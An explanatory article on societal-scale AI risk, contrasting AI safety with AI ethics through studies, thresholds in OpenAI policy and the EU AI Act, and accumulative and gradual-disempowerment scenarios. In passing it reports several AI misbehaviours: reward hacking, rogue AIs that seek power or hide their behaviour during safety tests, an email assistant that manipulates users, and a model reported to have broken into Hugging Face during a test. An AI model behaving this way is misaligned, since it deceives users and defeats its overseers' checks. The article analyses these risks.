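# Societal-scale risk as a focus for AI safety research, and how it is separated from AI ethics

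## Background: AI safety, AI ethics and the organisations involved

A societal-scale risk is a risk of harm large enough to damage a society, or humanity, as a whole. Some groups in AI safety, a field that developed around accidents, misuse and loss of control of AI systems, focus on these risks. They work on the safety of machine-learning systems (programs that learn their behaviour from data) and use the scale of the harm to distinguish their work from AI ethics, the neighbouring field that studies fairness, accountability, transparency and justice in AI systems and their use. Researchers disagree about what AI safety should cover, and much of that disagreement is about using scale to set the boundary.

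*Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) traces AI safety and AI ethics to technology ethics, science and technology studies, and safety engineering. It dates their emergence as organised fields to the mid-2010s, when AI systems came into practical use.

### AI ethics

AI ethics gained momentum from documented harms in systems already on sale. The best-known case comes from *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), which tested three commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. The paper first sorted the faces in two standard test collections by skin type, using a scale from dermatology, and found that lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of one collection and 86.2% of the other. A program could therefore do badly on darker faces and still earn a good overall score. Buolamwini and Gebru then built a balanced collection and ran the three programs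 on it. The programs did worst on darker-skinned women, with error rates as high as 34.7%, while none was wrong more than 0.8% of the time on lighter-skinned men.

An outside test of this sort is called an algorithm audit. *Problematic Machine Behavior* (2021), a review of the audit literature, traces many later audits back to *Gender Shades*. One audit of five commercial image-tagging systems again found worse performance on dark skin, and a follow-up study found gaps in three more commercial products. The review also points out that auditors who checked only sex or only skin type would have missed the largest gaps in the original study. The programs did somewhat worse on women than on men, and somewhat worse on dark skin than on light, but the gaps grew when the auditors looked at sex and skin type together.

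*Gender Shades* appeared at the first meeting of what is now the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT), held at New York University's law school in February 2018. According to ACM FAccT, the meeting grew out of a workshop on the same themes in machine learning that had run for over four years. The organisers expected more than 450 people and selected 17 peer-reviewed papers. They wanted lawyers and social scientists to attend alongside computer scientists. One of the two award-winning papers was a case study of a program that helps staff at a child-maltreatment hotline in Pennsylvania decide which calls to follow up.

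The field's other main conference, on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES), first met three weeks earlier in New Orleans. Its programme included work on both AI safety and AI ethics, so it fits less well into a history of two separate fields. *The First AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society Program Guide* (2018) lists a session on value alignment, which included a paper on a design meant to keep an AI system open to human correction. The next session, an hour later and under the same chair, was on bias and fairness. The conference opened with a public panel on "the advent and consequences of superhuman intelligence". Its sponsors included the Future of Life Institute and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, two nonprofits whose main concern is large-scale risk.

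### AI safety

AI safety began with a question less tied to any product. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked what would happen if people built a superintelligence, a machine far more capable than any human. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought the question to a wide public. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) summarises his view: the possible outcomes, good and bad, are so extreme that research on keeping such a machine aligned with human purposes has to come before anyone builds it. Yudkowsky went further and argued that any superintelligence derived from current methods would be uncontrollable and would lead to human extinction. Roytburg and Miller also think the field has been heavily influenced by effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to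 wherever they will do the most good. Many of its members give very high priority to preventing extinction.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) turned these worries into a programme for machine-learning researchers, and its tone is different. The researchers, who worked at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, wrote about accidents, which they defined as unintended and harmful behaviour that comes from the poor design of an AI system. They mention scenarios with superintelligent agents mainly to set them aside, because they think accidents can be discussed productively without such scenarios, which may lead to "unnecessarily speculative discussions that lack precision".

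Their running example is an imaginary robot that cleans offices, and they sort its possible accidents by the point at which the design went wrong:

- The designer may write down the wrong objective, that is, the wrong formal score for the system to maximise. If the robot earns reward only for moving a box across the room, it will probably knock over a vase that stands in the way, because nothing in its score mentions vases. The robot may also find a trick that earns the score without doing the job, which the paper calls reward hacking.
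- The designer may know what good behaviour looks like but be unable to check it often enough. The robot should throw away a stray candy wrapper and keep a stray phone, and nobody has time to rule on every object it picks up.
- The objective may be right and the learning may still go wrong. A robot that experiments with mopping strategies might put a wet mop into an electrical outlet. Or it might learn its habits on a factory floor and then use the same harsh cleaning materials in an office.

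Nothing in this scheme depends on the size of the harm. A medical program that gives a wrong diagnosis with such confidence that no doctor looks again is one of the paper's own examples, and its victim is a single patient. Amodei and colleagues thought small accidents "a very concrete threat" and found the risk of larger ones harder to gauge. The failures in *Gender Shades* would arguably have counted as well, since poorly curated training data is among the causes that the 2016 paper names. (Buolamwini and Gebru measured the public face collections and not the companies' own training data, so this explanation is likely but their figures do not prove it.)

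The paper strongly supported ethics work on privacy and fairness, and listed both, along with transparency and deliberate abuse, as related problems in safety. To the extent that it set its own subject apart, it did so by the cause of the harm, separating accidents from discrimination and attacks while expecting the two categories to overlap.

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) contrasts the 2016 list with a survey of unsolved problems by Dan Hendrycks and co-authors, who used "safety" more broadly. Their list includes monitoring AI systems and "systemic safety", which concerns the setting in which a system operates. One example is the threat to computer networks from attackers with AI tools. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) takes three of the 2016 problems, finds a real-world case that fits each, and looks for the parts of the case that the technical categories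 leave out.

The two fields also publish differently. The FAccT and AIES conferences have published peer-reviewed ethics research since 2018. For *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) collected 942 papers from FAccT and 833 from AIES, but they found no peer-reviewed conference devoted to AI safety alone. For AI safety, they extended an existing collection of peer-reviewed papers with work from 35 laboratories and individual authors, because safety researchers often release their newest results as preprints and blog posts. Much of the field's work is therefore missing from the peer-reviewed literature.

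### Alignment, misuse, bias and existential risk

*Alignment* means getting an AI system to pursue what its designers or users intend. The cleaning robot could fail at this if it were rewarded for seeing no mess in an office. It might disable its own vision, which would earn the reward but leave the floor dirty. Roytburg and Miller point out that researchers in AI ethics often start with a different question, namely whose values and interests the objective represents.

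*Misuse* is the deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm. In a summary of its research on catastrophic risks, the Center for AI Safety gives the example of someone who uses AI to engineer a new pandemic. Most misuse is on a far smaller scale, such as fraud, harassment and fake intimate images, which can ruin a victim's life without threatening society. In misalignment, the bad intention lies in the system rather than the person using it, and a remedy for one problem may do nothing for the other. *Isn't the real concern that people will misuse AI?*, an explainer on the discussion forum LessWrong, makes this point about the most extreme cases, where well-meaning people could still cause a disaster by deploying a powerful system whose goals they had got wrong.

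AI researchers use *bias* to mean systematic error, and AI ethics is concerned with errors that fall more heavily on some groups than on others. *Problematic Machine Behavior* reports a case in which image classifiers recognised household items substantially better when the items came from high-income homes. Imbalanced training data is enough to produce this result, even if no one intended it.

*Existential risk* is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The standard illustration is Bostrom's thought experiment about a superintelligent machine whose only goal is to make paperclips, and which turns everything it can reach, including people, into paperclips or the means of making them. Roytburg and Miller connect this story with the vase in the 2016 paper. The mechanism is the same in both cases, because the machine's objective leaves out most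 of what people care about, but Bostrom's machine is much more capable. *Catastrophic risk* is a broader term for the risk of very large harm, which laws and company policies often quantify as a number of deaths or a sum of money.

These terms cover harms of very different sizes. An alignment failure may break a single vase or, if Bostrom is right, cause human extinction. Misuse can range from forging a photograph to starting a pandemic.

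### The Center for AI Safety and its 2023 statement

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit in San Francisco, describes its purpose as reducing "societal-scale risks" from AI. Dan Hendrycks, the computer scientist behind the wider list of safety problems, founded it with Oliver Zhang in 2022. CAIS conducts research, advocates for safety standards, and does what it calls field-building, which includes courses, fellowships and a shared computing cluster for safety researchers. It does not separate safety from ethics completely, since one of its courses is titled "AI Safety, Ethics, & Society". It also still works on older safety problems, and in September 2026 it released CheatBench, which tests how far AI agents game their rewards, a problem illustrated earlier by the robot that disables its own vision.

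CAIS became widely known on 30 May 2023, when it published a single sentence on AI and extinction. The sentence calls for treating the reduction of that risk as "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". The word "other" makes extinction one of several societal-scale risks. According to a preamble quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and the statement was kept short to make that easier. The announcement on LessWrong, *Statement on AI Extinction*, expressed the hope of making concern about such risks more respectable in public.

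More than 350 people had signed the statement when it was released, as Roose reported in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* (2023), and the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) now counts over 700. Its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) first lists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, along with Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Another signatory was Dario Amodei, first-named author of the 2016 paper that framed AI risk in terms of accidents and, by 2023, chief executive of Anthropic, another leading AI company. Meta's leaders did not sign, nor did Yann LeCun, then head of Meta's AI research and also a Turing laureate, as IT Brew noted in *AI CEOs sign statement warning they're ushering in risk of extinction* (2023).

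Sceptics immediately pointed out that many signatories were building the technology they warned about and stood to gain if the public thought it so powerful. The Los Angeles Times, in *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023), raised the possibility that the warning was a marketing ploy. Others, including Timnit Gebru, co-author of *Gender Shades*, objected that talk of future extinction draws attention away from the harm AI does now. Hendrycks had tried to answer this objection in the press release, where he listed malicious use and misinformation among the immediate risks to address. That summer, Brauner and Chan argued in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (2023) for discussing both kinds of harm.

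In 2016, Amodei and colleagues defined their subject by how a harm comes about, whereas CAIS defines its own by how large the harm could be. The CAIS definition would include an engineered pandemic, which Amodei and colleagues leave to the study of abuse, and would exclude the misdiagnosis of a single patient. Should researchers define safety work by the scale of the harm, and what do they lose if they do?

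## What makes a risk societal in scale

Researchers who define safety work by the scale of harm need a way to tell which harms are large enough. In *TASRA*, the computer scientists Critch and Russell (2023) distinguish harm to an entire society, which they call "societal-scale", from harm to individual persons. They also count harm to individuals or groups as societal-scale when it is "sufficiently widespread".

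A harm can therefore qualify either by damaging something a whole society depends on, such as its financial system, or by affecting a great many people individually. Critch and Russell don't say how many people are enough or how badly each must suffer, so it is unclear whether many harms meet their definition.

The definition also concerns only the size of the harm, not its probability. Someone will almost certainly die in a car crash tomorrow, while an engineered pandemic is far less likely in any given year, but only the pandemic would be societal in scale. The definition therefore doesn't determine how much effort an unlikely but enormous harm deserves.

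### The dimensions of scale

The size of a harm depends on several independent factors. The most obvious is the number of people it reaches. Critch and Russell imagine a chatbot that persuades one person to spend a lunch break in Central Park, where that person has a relaxing walk. If a million copies, each behaving exactly as the single one did, persuade a million people to go at once, the park becomes terribly crowded. Critch and Russell conclude that an AI system should act differently, and usually more cautiously, when many copies of it are running. This property, which they call scope sensitivity, would require each copy to have at least rough information about the number of others.

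Whether a risk is societal in scale doesn't depend on how badly it harms each person. Small amounts of lead in food do too little damage per meal for anyone eating it to notice, but over time the lead can harm mental health across a population and then weaken the institutions that rely on healthy people. A fatal crash kills someone but leaves most of society unaffected.

Harm can also come all at once or over years. In the "flash crash" of 2010, interactions among stock-trading programs from many companies wiped more than $1 trillion off the US stock market within minutes. Critch and Russell contrast this kind of event with a fictional email assistant that suggests replies and explains its reasons. The assistant gets more approval from users when it makes them nervous about offending their friends, so it learns to do this more. Years pass before everyone notices the pattern, and by then many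 people have become excessively distrustful.

The flash crash also shows why it matters whether people can undo the damage. People intervened afterwards and reversed the crash, so it did much less lasting harm than the figure of $1 trillion suggests. Harm can be permanent for a person but not for a society, which normally recovers from a single death.

Finally, a harm may damage institutions without first injuring anyone in particular. In another story in *TASRA*, neighbouring governments use AI software to help negotiate treaties. The software learns to settle the short-term disputes that bother individual officials while making the agreements between their governments ever more complicated. Trade slowly declines and wars become more frequent. In the early years, no citizen could point to an injury, because the damage is to the governments' ability to deal with each other. *A Taxonomy of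 Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024) gives a political example, in which subtle manipulation of campaign messages changes an election result without violating any one person's rights.

A death toll reflects how many people were harmed and how severely, but nothing else on this list. A sum of money can capture some damage to institutions, but it doesn't show whether a loss was permanent or reversed within hours. This is a problem for laws and company policies, which mostly rely on these two measures.

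### Why societal-scale is wider than existential

An existential risk is at the extreme of both severity and permanence. Every existential risk is therefore societal in scale, but most societal-scale risks are not existential. The flash crash, for example, was societal in scale by most standards but came nowhere near threatening human survival. The wording of the 2023 statement on extinction already implied this distinction. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, the company's first policy on dangerous models, published the same year, similarly states in a footnote that catastrophic risk "includes, but is not limited to, existential risk".

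The wider notion of societal-scale risk includes much of what AI ethics studies. Critch and Russell describe racism, misinformation and election interference as risk factors that affect humanity's ability "to function and survive as a healthy civilization". A test of scale would therefore leave a single biased decision to AI ethics, but not necessarily the whole subject of bias. Anyone who uses scale to separate the two fields has to explain how to classify bias that affects millions of people.

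### Critch and Russell's six types

A 2022 draft of the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards body, separated harm to individuals from "societal harm" and from harm to large systems such as the global supply chain. In 2023, Critch and Russell reprinted a figure from this draft and annotated it to mark what they consider societal-scale risks.

They then sorted such risks with a method from safety engineering. Engineers who want to be sure that they have thought of every way a machine can fail often draw a fault tree. It starts from the failure and divides it, step by step, into possibilities that together leave nothing out. Critch and Russell's tree starts from the condition that AI technology has caused harm at a societal scale. It then asks up to five questions about the people who created the technology. A "no" assigns the harm to a type, and a "yes" leads to the next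 question:

1. Is one group, such as a company or a military, primarily accountable for the technology? If not, the type is *diffusion of responsibility*. The flash crash belongs here, since it came from the trading programs of many companies.
2. Did the creators expect the technology to have a major impact on society? If not, the harm was *bigger than expected*. In one story, a company generates artificial hate speech to train a filter, and the collection leaks onto the internet, where people who want to incite hatred start using it.
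3. Did the creators expect a substantial risk? If not, the harm was *worse than expected*. The email assistant that makes its users distrustful is an example.
4. Did the creators intend harm? If not, the type is *willful indifference*. A fictional company's automated testing system finds that it can gain users by making them cause problems for each other that only the company's tools can solve. Some employees object, but the strategy is profitable, and outside auditors can't understand the system well enough to prove anything.
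5. Were the creators mainly acting for a state? If not, the type is *criminal weaponization*, as when someone adapts the software of delivery drones to carry explosives. If they were, it is *state weaponization*, as when armies use drones for mass killing.

The longest of their stories concerns diffusion of responsibility. Companies adopt software that automates management, and those that keep human workers can't match the prices of those that don't. Eventually a group of fully automated companies in mining, construction, freight and manufacturing can supply one another with everything they need. Critch and Russell call this group a "production web". Its software has learned to pursue profit, size and market share by imitating human executives, and nothing in its trade depends on people's well-being. It depletes farmland, drinking water and even oxygen. By the time people agree that they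 should stop it, they depend on it for their basic needs.

Most research papers on societal-scale risk had focused on a single advanced system with the wrong goals. The production web could lead to extinction without such a system. Unlike the flash crash, which was a real event, the production web is fictional and can at most make such an outcome conceivable.

Critch and Russell admit that an exhaustive classification need not be useful. Sorting all harms by whether they occurred on a prime-numbered day of the month, for example, would teach us nothing. They classify risks by accountability because it suggests where to look for new risks and what to do about them. Better audits might help with a company that is indifferent to the harm it causes, but a harm that no company caused alone calls for an institution that monitors interactions among many systems.

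However, the tree is seriously limited as a definition of scale because it applies only after someone has decided that a harm is societal. Its questions are about who was responsible and what they foresaw, and most of them would apply equally to a cleaning robot that breaks one vase.

### The Center for AI Safety's four sources

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) also classifies large-scale harms by where they come from, and it uses four sources of catastrophic risk.

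*Malicious use* covers deliberate harm, such as an engineered pandemic. As evidence of the risk, CAIS cites a 2022 case in which researchers repurposed a medical AI system and generated 40,000 potential chemical warfare agents in a few hours. These were only molecular designs, and turning one into a weapon would take much more work. CAIS also includes propaganda, censorship and surveillance in this category, since a government could use them to entrench its power.

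An *AI race* is competition that pushes companies or countries to hand control to AI too quickly. Armies might automate retaliation to the point that a minor accident grows into a war before anyone can intervene. CAIS compares this to the flash crash. Companies might automate so much work that people come to depend on AI for their basic needs, much as in the production web story.

*Organisational risks* are accidents at the organisations that develop AI. CAIS compares them to the loss of the space shuttle Challenger and the nuclear accident at Chernobyl. An AI developer might leak a dangerous model or let someone steal it. CAIS also mentions that OpenAI researchers once accidentally modified a language model so that it produced "maximally bad output".

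The fourth source is *rogue AIs*, systems that escape human control. They may pursue a flawed objective, drift from their original goals, seek power or hide what they are doing during safety tests. CAIS gives small-scale evidence, such as a program that was supposed to win a boat race but went in circles collecting points instead. This makes the failure believable, but we can't infer from it how much damage a more capable system would do.

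The two classifications partly overlap. Malicious use corresponds fairly well to weaponization by criminals and states, and many of the race scenarios involve diffuse responsibility. A rogue AI has no fixed place in Critch and Russell's tree, because the tree classifies harm by what people did and expected. If a company deployed the system in good faith, the harm would count as worse than expected. If the company knew the danger and went ahead for profit, the harm would count as willful indifference. The CAIS list is probably more convenient for a group looking for technical problems to solve, because it treats the system's behaviour as a separate source of risk. Neither list specifies how large a harm must be to count as societal in scale.

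### Thresholds in company policy and law

A developer with legal duties concerning "catastrophic" or "systemic" risks needs something more definite than "sufficiently widespread". OpenAI has published two policies with quite different figures.

OpenAI uses its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) to decide whether a model needs special safeguards before release or during development. The framework covers "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI set this high bar so that the gravest risks would get attention in proportion to their size, and it handles many smaller harms by other means.

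OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* exists to meet legal requirements. It covers catastrophic risk under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) and systemic risk under the EU AI Act and the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Its threshold is much lower, at more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion of property damage or losses, from a single incident. OpenAI acknowledges in the document that its Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently.

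The EU AI Act defines systemic risk without giving a figure. In the text that Uuk and colleagues quote, such a risk must have "a significant impact on the Union market" and be able to spread widely through the products that companies build on a model.

| Text | Term | People harmed | Money lost | Timing or reversibility | Risks it names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critch and Russell | Societal-scale harm | An entire society, or "sufficiently widespread" harm to individuals | No figure | No condition | Six types, by who is accountable |
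| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Severe harm | Thousands dead or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars | For the risks it tracks most closely, harm must be instantaneous or irremediable | Biological and chemical; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework, for California and the EU | Systemic risk, including California's "catastrophic risk" | More than 50 deaths | $1 billion | A single incident, for the figures | Cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear; harmful manipulation; loss of control |
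| EU AI Act, quoted by Uuk and colleagues | Systemic risk | No figure | No figure, but a significant impact on the EU market | Must be able to spread at scale | Many, including major accidents, weapons, loss of control and discrimination |

An incident that killed 500 people would exceed the 50-death figure in OpenAI's governance framework but fall well short of severe harm in its preparedness framework. The dollar figures differ even more, since "hundreds of billions" is at least 200 times $1 billion. The ratio of money to lives also differs. The governance framework's $1 billion and 50 deaths work out to $20 million per death, while the preparedness framework's hundreds of billions and thousands of deaths work out to something like $100 million. OpenAI gives no sign that it intended these ratios, so the difference may simply come from choosing round numbers.

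The legal figure of 50 is low. An airliner crash can kill more people than that, and a large country can absorb such a loss, terrible as it is, without damage to the society as a whole. An event can therefore be catastrophic under the law without being societal-scale in Critch and Russell's sense. A low figure may still be sensible in a law meant to make developers prepare early.

The figure for severe harm may soon change. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). One of its unreleased models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test, and the company thought that its upcoming model Astra might have reached the "critical" threshold for cyber capability. But the April 2025 version was still in use on 1 September, when OpenAI's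 *Path to Astra* linked to it as the standard by which the company judged that Astra had crossed that threshold.

### What a threshold requires besides size

Severe harm alone does not get a risk onto the list that OpenAI tracks most closely. Under the OpenAI framework, the risk must meet five criteria:

- It must be *plausible*, which means that someone can identify a causal path from the AI capability to severe harm.
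- It must be *measurable*, so that tests of a model can track the danger.
- It must be *severe*, in the sense of thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars.
- It must be *net new*. If people could already have caused the same harm at the same scale and cost with the tools of 2021, it doesn't count.
- It must be *instantaneous or irremediable*, so that people either feel the harm at once or have no feasible way to put it right.

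Because the last criterion uses "or", a slow harm can still qualify if nobody has the means to remedy it, but not if people could remedy it and never do. The requirement that a harm be new would exclude much long-standing discrimination, however many people it affects.

The 2025 revision of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework dropped persuasion, which was a separate category in the first version. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, thezvi quotes the company's explanation that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion" and finds it "entirely unpersuasive". The first version set its highest level of persuasion risk at content that could move almost anyone to act on a belief, and a system that could produce such content sounds dangerous enough to include. thezvi accepts that much of the response to persuasion must come from society at large, but does not think this excuses OpenAI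 from tracking the risk.

OpenAI's governance framework includes harmful manipulation, with influence operations and election interference as examples. The company calls its approach to this risk exploratory and thinks that monitoring a model after release may work better than testing it beforehand. This is a reasonable explanation for leaving persuasion out of a policy built around tests before release. But it doesn't imply that manipulating a whole electorate is too small a harm, so a company's list of tracked risks isn't necessarily a list of the largest ones.

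### Systemic risk in the EU AI Act

In its older, financial sense, *systemic risk* is the danger that connected failures will bring down the whole financial system. The EU AI Act defines the term differently, and Uuk and colleagues adopt its definition. It requires the risk to be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks, and to have a significant impact on the EU market. This impact may result from the models' reach, or from actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

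Recital 110, an explanatory passage in the Act, gives examples that include major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, weapons and loss of control. It also lists harmful bias and discrimination "with risks to individuals, communities or societies", and a chain reaction that could affect an entire city. The EU's notion therefore includes risks to a single city or community, as well as subjects that belong to AI ethics. OpenAI's governance framework, which serves as the company's public summary under the Code of Practice, covers a narrower set of four categories that does not include discrimination.

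Academic writers have used the notion at least as broadly. From 1,781 documents, Uuk and colleagues selected 86 that discussed large-scale risks from AI and grouped the risks into 13 categories: control, democracy, discrimination, economy, environment, fundamental rights, governance, harms to non-humans, information, irreversible change, power, security and warfare. They also found 50 sources of risk, including opaque models, unclear responsibility and the difficulty of noticing harm. They conclude that systemic risks rarely have a single source and "tend to be cumulative rather than sudden".

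This conclusion describes what the literature discusses, and the researchers did not assess how plausible any of the risks are. Their method may also have favoured some risks over others. They searched academic databases for terms such as "societal impact" and "existential risk", and excluded blogs and websites, where AI safety researchers publish much of their work. A review that included those sources might well have found more about sudden catastrophes. The categories also differ in kind. Discrimination is a harm, weak governance is more of a cause, and irreversible change is a property that a harm in almost any other category could have.

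### Four cases

Suppose a self-driving car kills one pedestrian. The death is sudden, irreversible and as severe as a harm can be for the victim, but it meets no definition of societal scale because it affects one person and leaves society's institutions intact. Even a series of such deaths might fall outside the laws on frontier AI, which apply to the most capable general-purpose models and probably would not cover software built only to drive. If one fault killed 60 people on the same morning, lawyers could also disagree about whether it was one incident or 60.

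A bank's AI system that refuses one person a loan because of a biased prediction also does harm below every threshold. The victim may be able to appeal or go to another bank. If all the banks in a country use the same biased model, the refusals may be widespread enough to meet Critch and Russell's threshold, and they would fit Uuk and colleagues' category of large-scale discrimination. The EU definition might also apply if the model is general-purpose. Very little would change under OpenAI's two policies, because no single refusal comes near $1 billion or 50 deaths, and biased lending was possible long before 2021.

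An engineered pathogen that spreads through the population is the easiest case to classify. OpenAI estimates that a new agent as dangerous as those in the US health authorities' highest class could cause millions of deaths. That meets both of OpenAI's figures, the EU recital mentions biological risks by name, and CAIS puts engineered pandemics first among malicious uses. But a pandemic of this size would not necessarily be existential, because humanity could survive it and recover. A much smaller attack, such as one that used a known toxin to kill 60 people, would pass the threshold of 50 but remain far below the threshold for severe harm.

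A power grid failure lasting several weeks is harder to classify. It hits infrastructure first, then harms people by disrupting hospitals, water supply and payments. CAIS mentions cyberattacks on power grids, and the EU recital covers disruption of critical sectors, so both would probably count it. Whether it met OpenAI's threshold for severe harm would depend on how large an area lost power and for how long. The preparedness framework counts "economic damage", which clearly includes lost production, but the governance framework counts "property damages or losses", which may not cover an idle factory. The damage is largely reversible because power eventually returns, except for any deaths during the outage.

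### What a single-incident rule leaves out

A rule that counts harm from a single incident has practical advantages. Investigators can ask what happened on a given day and whether a particular model contributed to it. They would find it much harder to show that one model was responsible for a gradual harm, such as a fall in trust between citizens. An incident also has a date, which helps a company know when to report it.

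A single-incident rule excludes harm that arrives in small pieces, however large the total. It would miss the email assistant that makes a large part of the population distrustful, and the treaty software under which trade declines over many years. If Uuk and colleagues are right that systemic risks are usually cumulative, the rule will miss most of them. It could even miss a route to extinction. In the story of the production web, conditions worsen so gradually that people struggle to agree on when to act, and the change becomes irreversible before anyone can point to a disaster with 50 deaths.

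OpenAI writes that systemic risk "includes" foreseeable risks of severe harm and gives the single-incident figures as one example, so it may consider other harms too. Its preparedness framework also covers a risk that the company is still researching, the ability of an AI system to copy itself and survive without human help. For that risk, OpenAI considers illegal acts that "collectively" cause severe harm, which means adding up the damage from many acts by the same system. OpenAI's definition of systemic risk does not include a similar total for harm from many different systems, or from millions of ordinary uses of one.

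## When many small harms become a risk to society

*Accumulative risk* is the risk that many smaller harms together weaken a society until it fails or cannot recover. Harms from millions of ordinary uses of AI become more dangerous when they affect one another. A large total alone doesn't make them a risk to society. Road accidents kill more than a million people a year, but the countries where they happen carry on much as before, because one crash does little to cause the next or to stop people from repairing the damage.

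### Decisive and accumulative risk

Most writing on existential risk from AI describes a sudden disaster with one cause, such as Bostrom's paperclip machine. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls this the decisive hypothesis. Her alternative, the accumulative hypothesis, is that smaller disruptions gradually wear down the systems people depend on until an event triggers an irreversible collapse.

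The outcome is equally bad on both hypotheses, but the causes differ. In the decisive case, the disruption comes from a single superintelligent system that can reach every part of the world's infrastructure. In the accumulative case, it comes from many AI systems, each of which affects only some areas, such as elections or stock markets. The effects then spread and make each other worse, possibly with partial recoveries along the way.

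The philosopher Toby Ord defined existential catastrophe as a single decisive event and not "any combination of events that is bad in sum", which seems to exclude an accumulation of small harms. The dispute is partly about words, since a collapse could be permanent even if it took thirty years.

Kasirzadeh illustrates her hypothesis with a story set in 2040. Personalised propaganda and faked recordings have made rational public debate nearly impossible. Criminals break into household devices and link them into networks that can attack power grids. Governments watch their citizens, who start to censor themselves. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth. Civilisation survives all this until an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Already unstable markets crash, and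 people riot. Distrust makes it harder to restore order, governments are too busy with their own crises to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

The earlier harms matter in this story because they remove the means of recovery. A society with trusted news and a stable economy would have a better chance of getting through a long blackout. The hypothesis is that even a modest disturbance could bring down a weakened society, but the trigger in this story is an attack on the grids of three continents, which might be catastrophic even for a healthy one. It is therefore hard to tell from the story how much the accumulated harms contributed.

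Kasirzadeh replies to two objections, one of which is that civilisations have collapsed before without causing extinction or irreversible decline. She answers that the modern world is far more interconnected, and points to COVID-19, which began in one region and soon disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic shows how fast a crisis can spread, but it is weak evidence that a collapse could be irreversible, because most economies recovered.

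The other objection is that nobody could track or predict so many interacting disruptions. She considers this complexity an advantage because it is closer to how the world works. She proposes monitoring for early signs of instability and using computer simulations to test the hypothesis. For now, the hypothesis is hard to confirm or refute because we don't know where the critical thresholds are.

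### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a route to existential catastrophe that doesn't need a triggering event. They think economies and governments serve people fairly well at present partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but more because these institutions can't function without people. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. In the United States, consumer spending accounts for about 70% of GDP, and about 60% of GDP pays for labour.

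If AI systems could do almost all of this work better and more cheaply, institutions would need people less and would have less reason to look after them. As in the story of the production web, competition between companies would encourage this change even if no AI system sought power. Countries would face similar pressure, since one that relied on human soldiers might fall behind its rivals.

This could look like success for a long time, because people might grow richer while their share of economic and political influence shrank. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In the extreme version, absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and people struggle to meet basic needs even as the economy grows. The scale of this risk is harder to measure by adding up individual harms than in Kasirzadeh's scenario, where many harms occur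 before the collapse. Here, people could be better off every year until they no longer had the power to change course.

Even if people notice the problem and try to stop it, Kulveit and colleagues think that a remedy in one area may cause trouble in another. Suppose a government taxes the profits of AI companies and pays everyone an income. The payments would protect people economically but weaken their political position, because they would depend on the state for money while the state would no longer depend on their work or taxes.

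The argument depends heavily on whether institutions serve people mainly because they need them. Kulveit and colleagues cite states funded by oil revenue, which tend to be less responsive to their citizens. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so a state that could manage without its citizens' taxes won't necessarily turn against them. A state that could also manage without their labour or human soldiers would be new, and we may not learn much about it from Norway.

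Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both accounts include only feedback that makes things worse. In his view, they show societies sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, although people have often changed the course of a technology by organising against it or refusing to use it. This is a little unfair, because Kasirzadeh allows for partial recoveries, and Kulveit and colleagues discuss regulation, taxes and cultural norms that could slow the process, though they expect these to be mostly stopgaps. Still, neither account gives much detail about who would resist and when they would succeed. Jedlička doesn't conclude that the danger is small, because he thinks conflict over the expected arrival of advanced AI could itself be very disruptive.

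### Ten employers and one model

Both accounts describe whole civilisations, so they are hard to test. Hiring is a smaller example where we can work out exactly what happens when separate decisions become connected.

Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject a qualified applicant 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten reject a given qualified applicant is 0.1^10, or one in ten billion. If all ten use the same model and it makes the same errors for each, the chance is one in ten.

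Now suppose a million qualified people apply to all ten employers. The expected results are roughly as follows:

| | Independent errors | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful rejections in total | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Applicants with no wrongful rejection | 349,000 | 900,000 |
| Applicants rejected by one or two employers | 581,000 | 0 |
| Applicants rejected by three to nine employers | 70,000 | 0 |
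| Applicants rejected by all ten | Almost certainly 0 | 100,000 |

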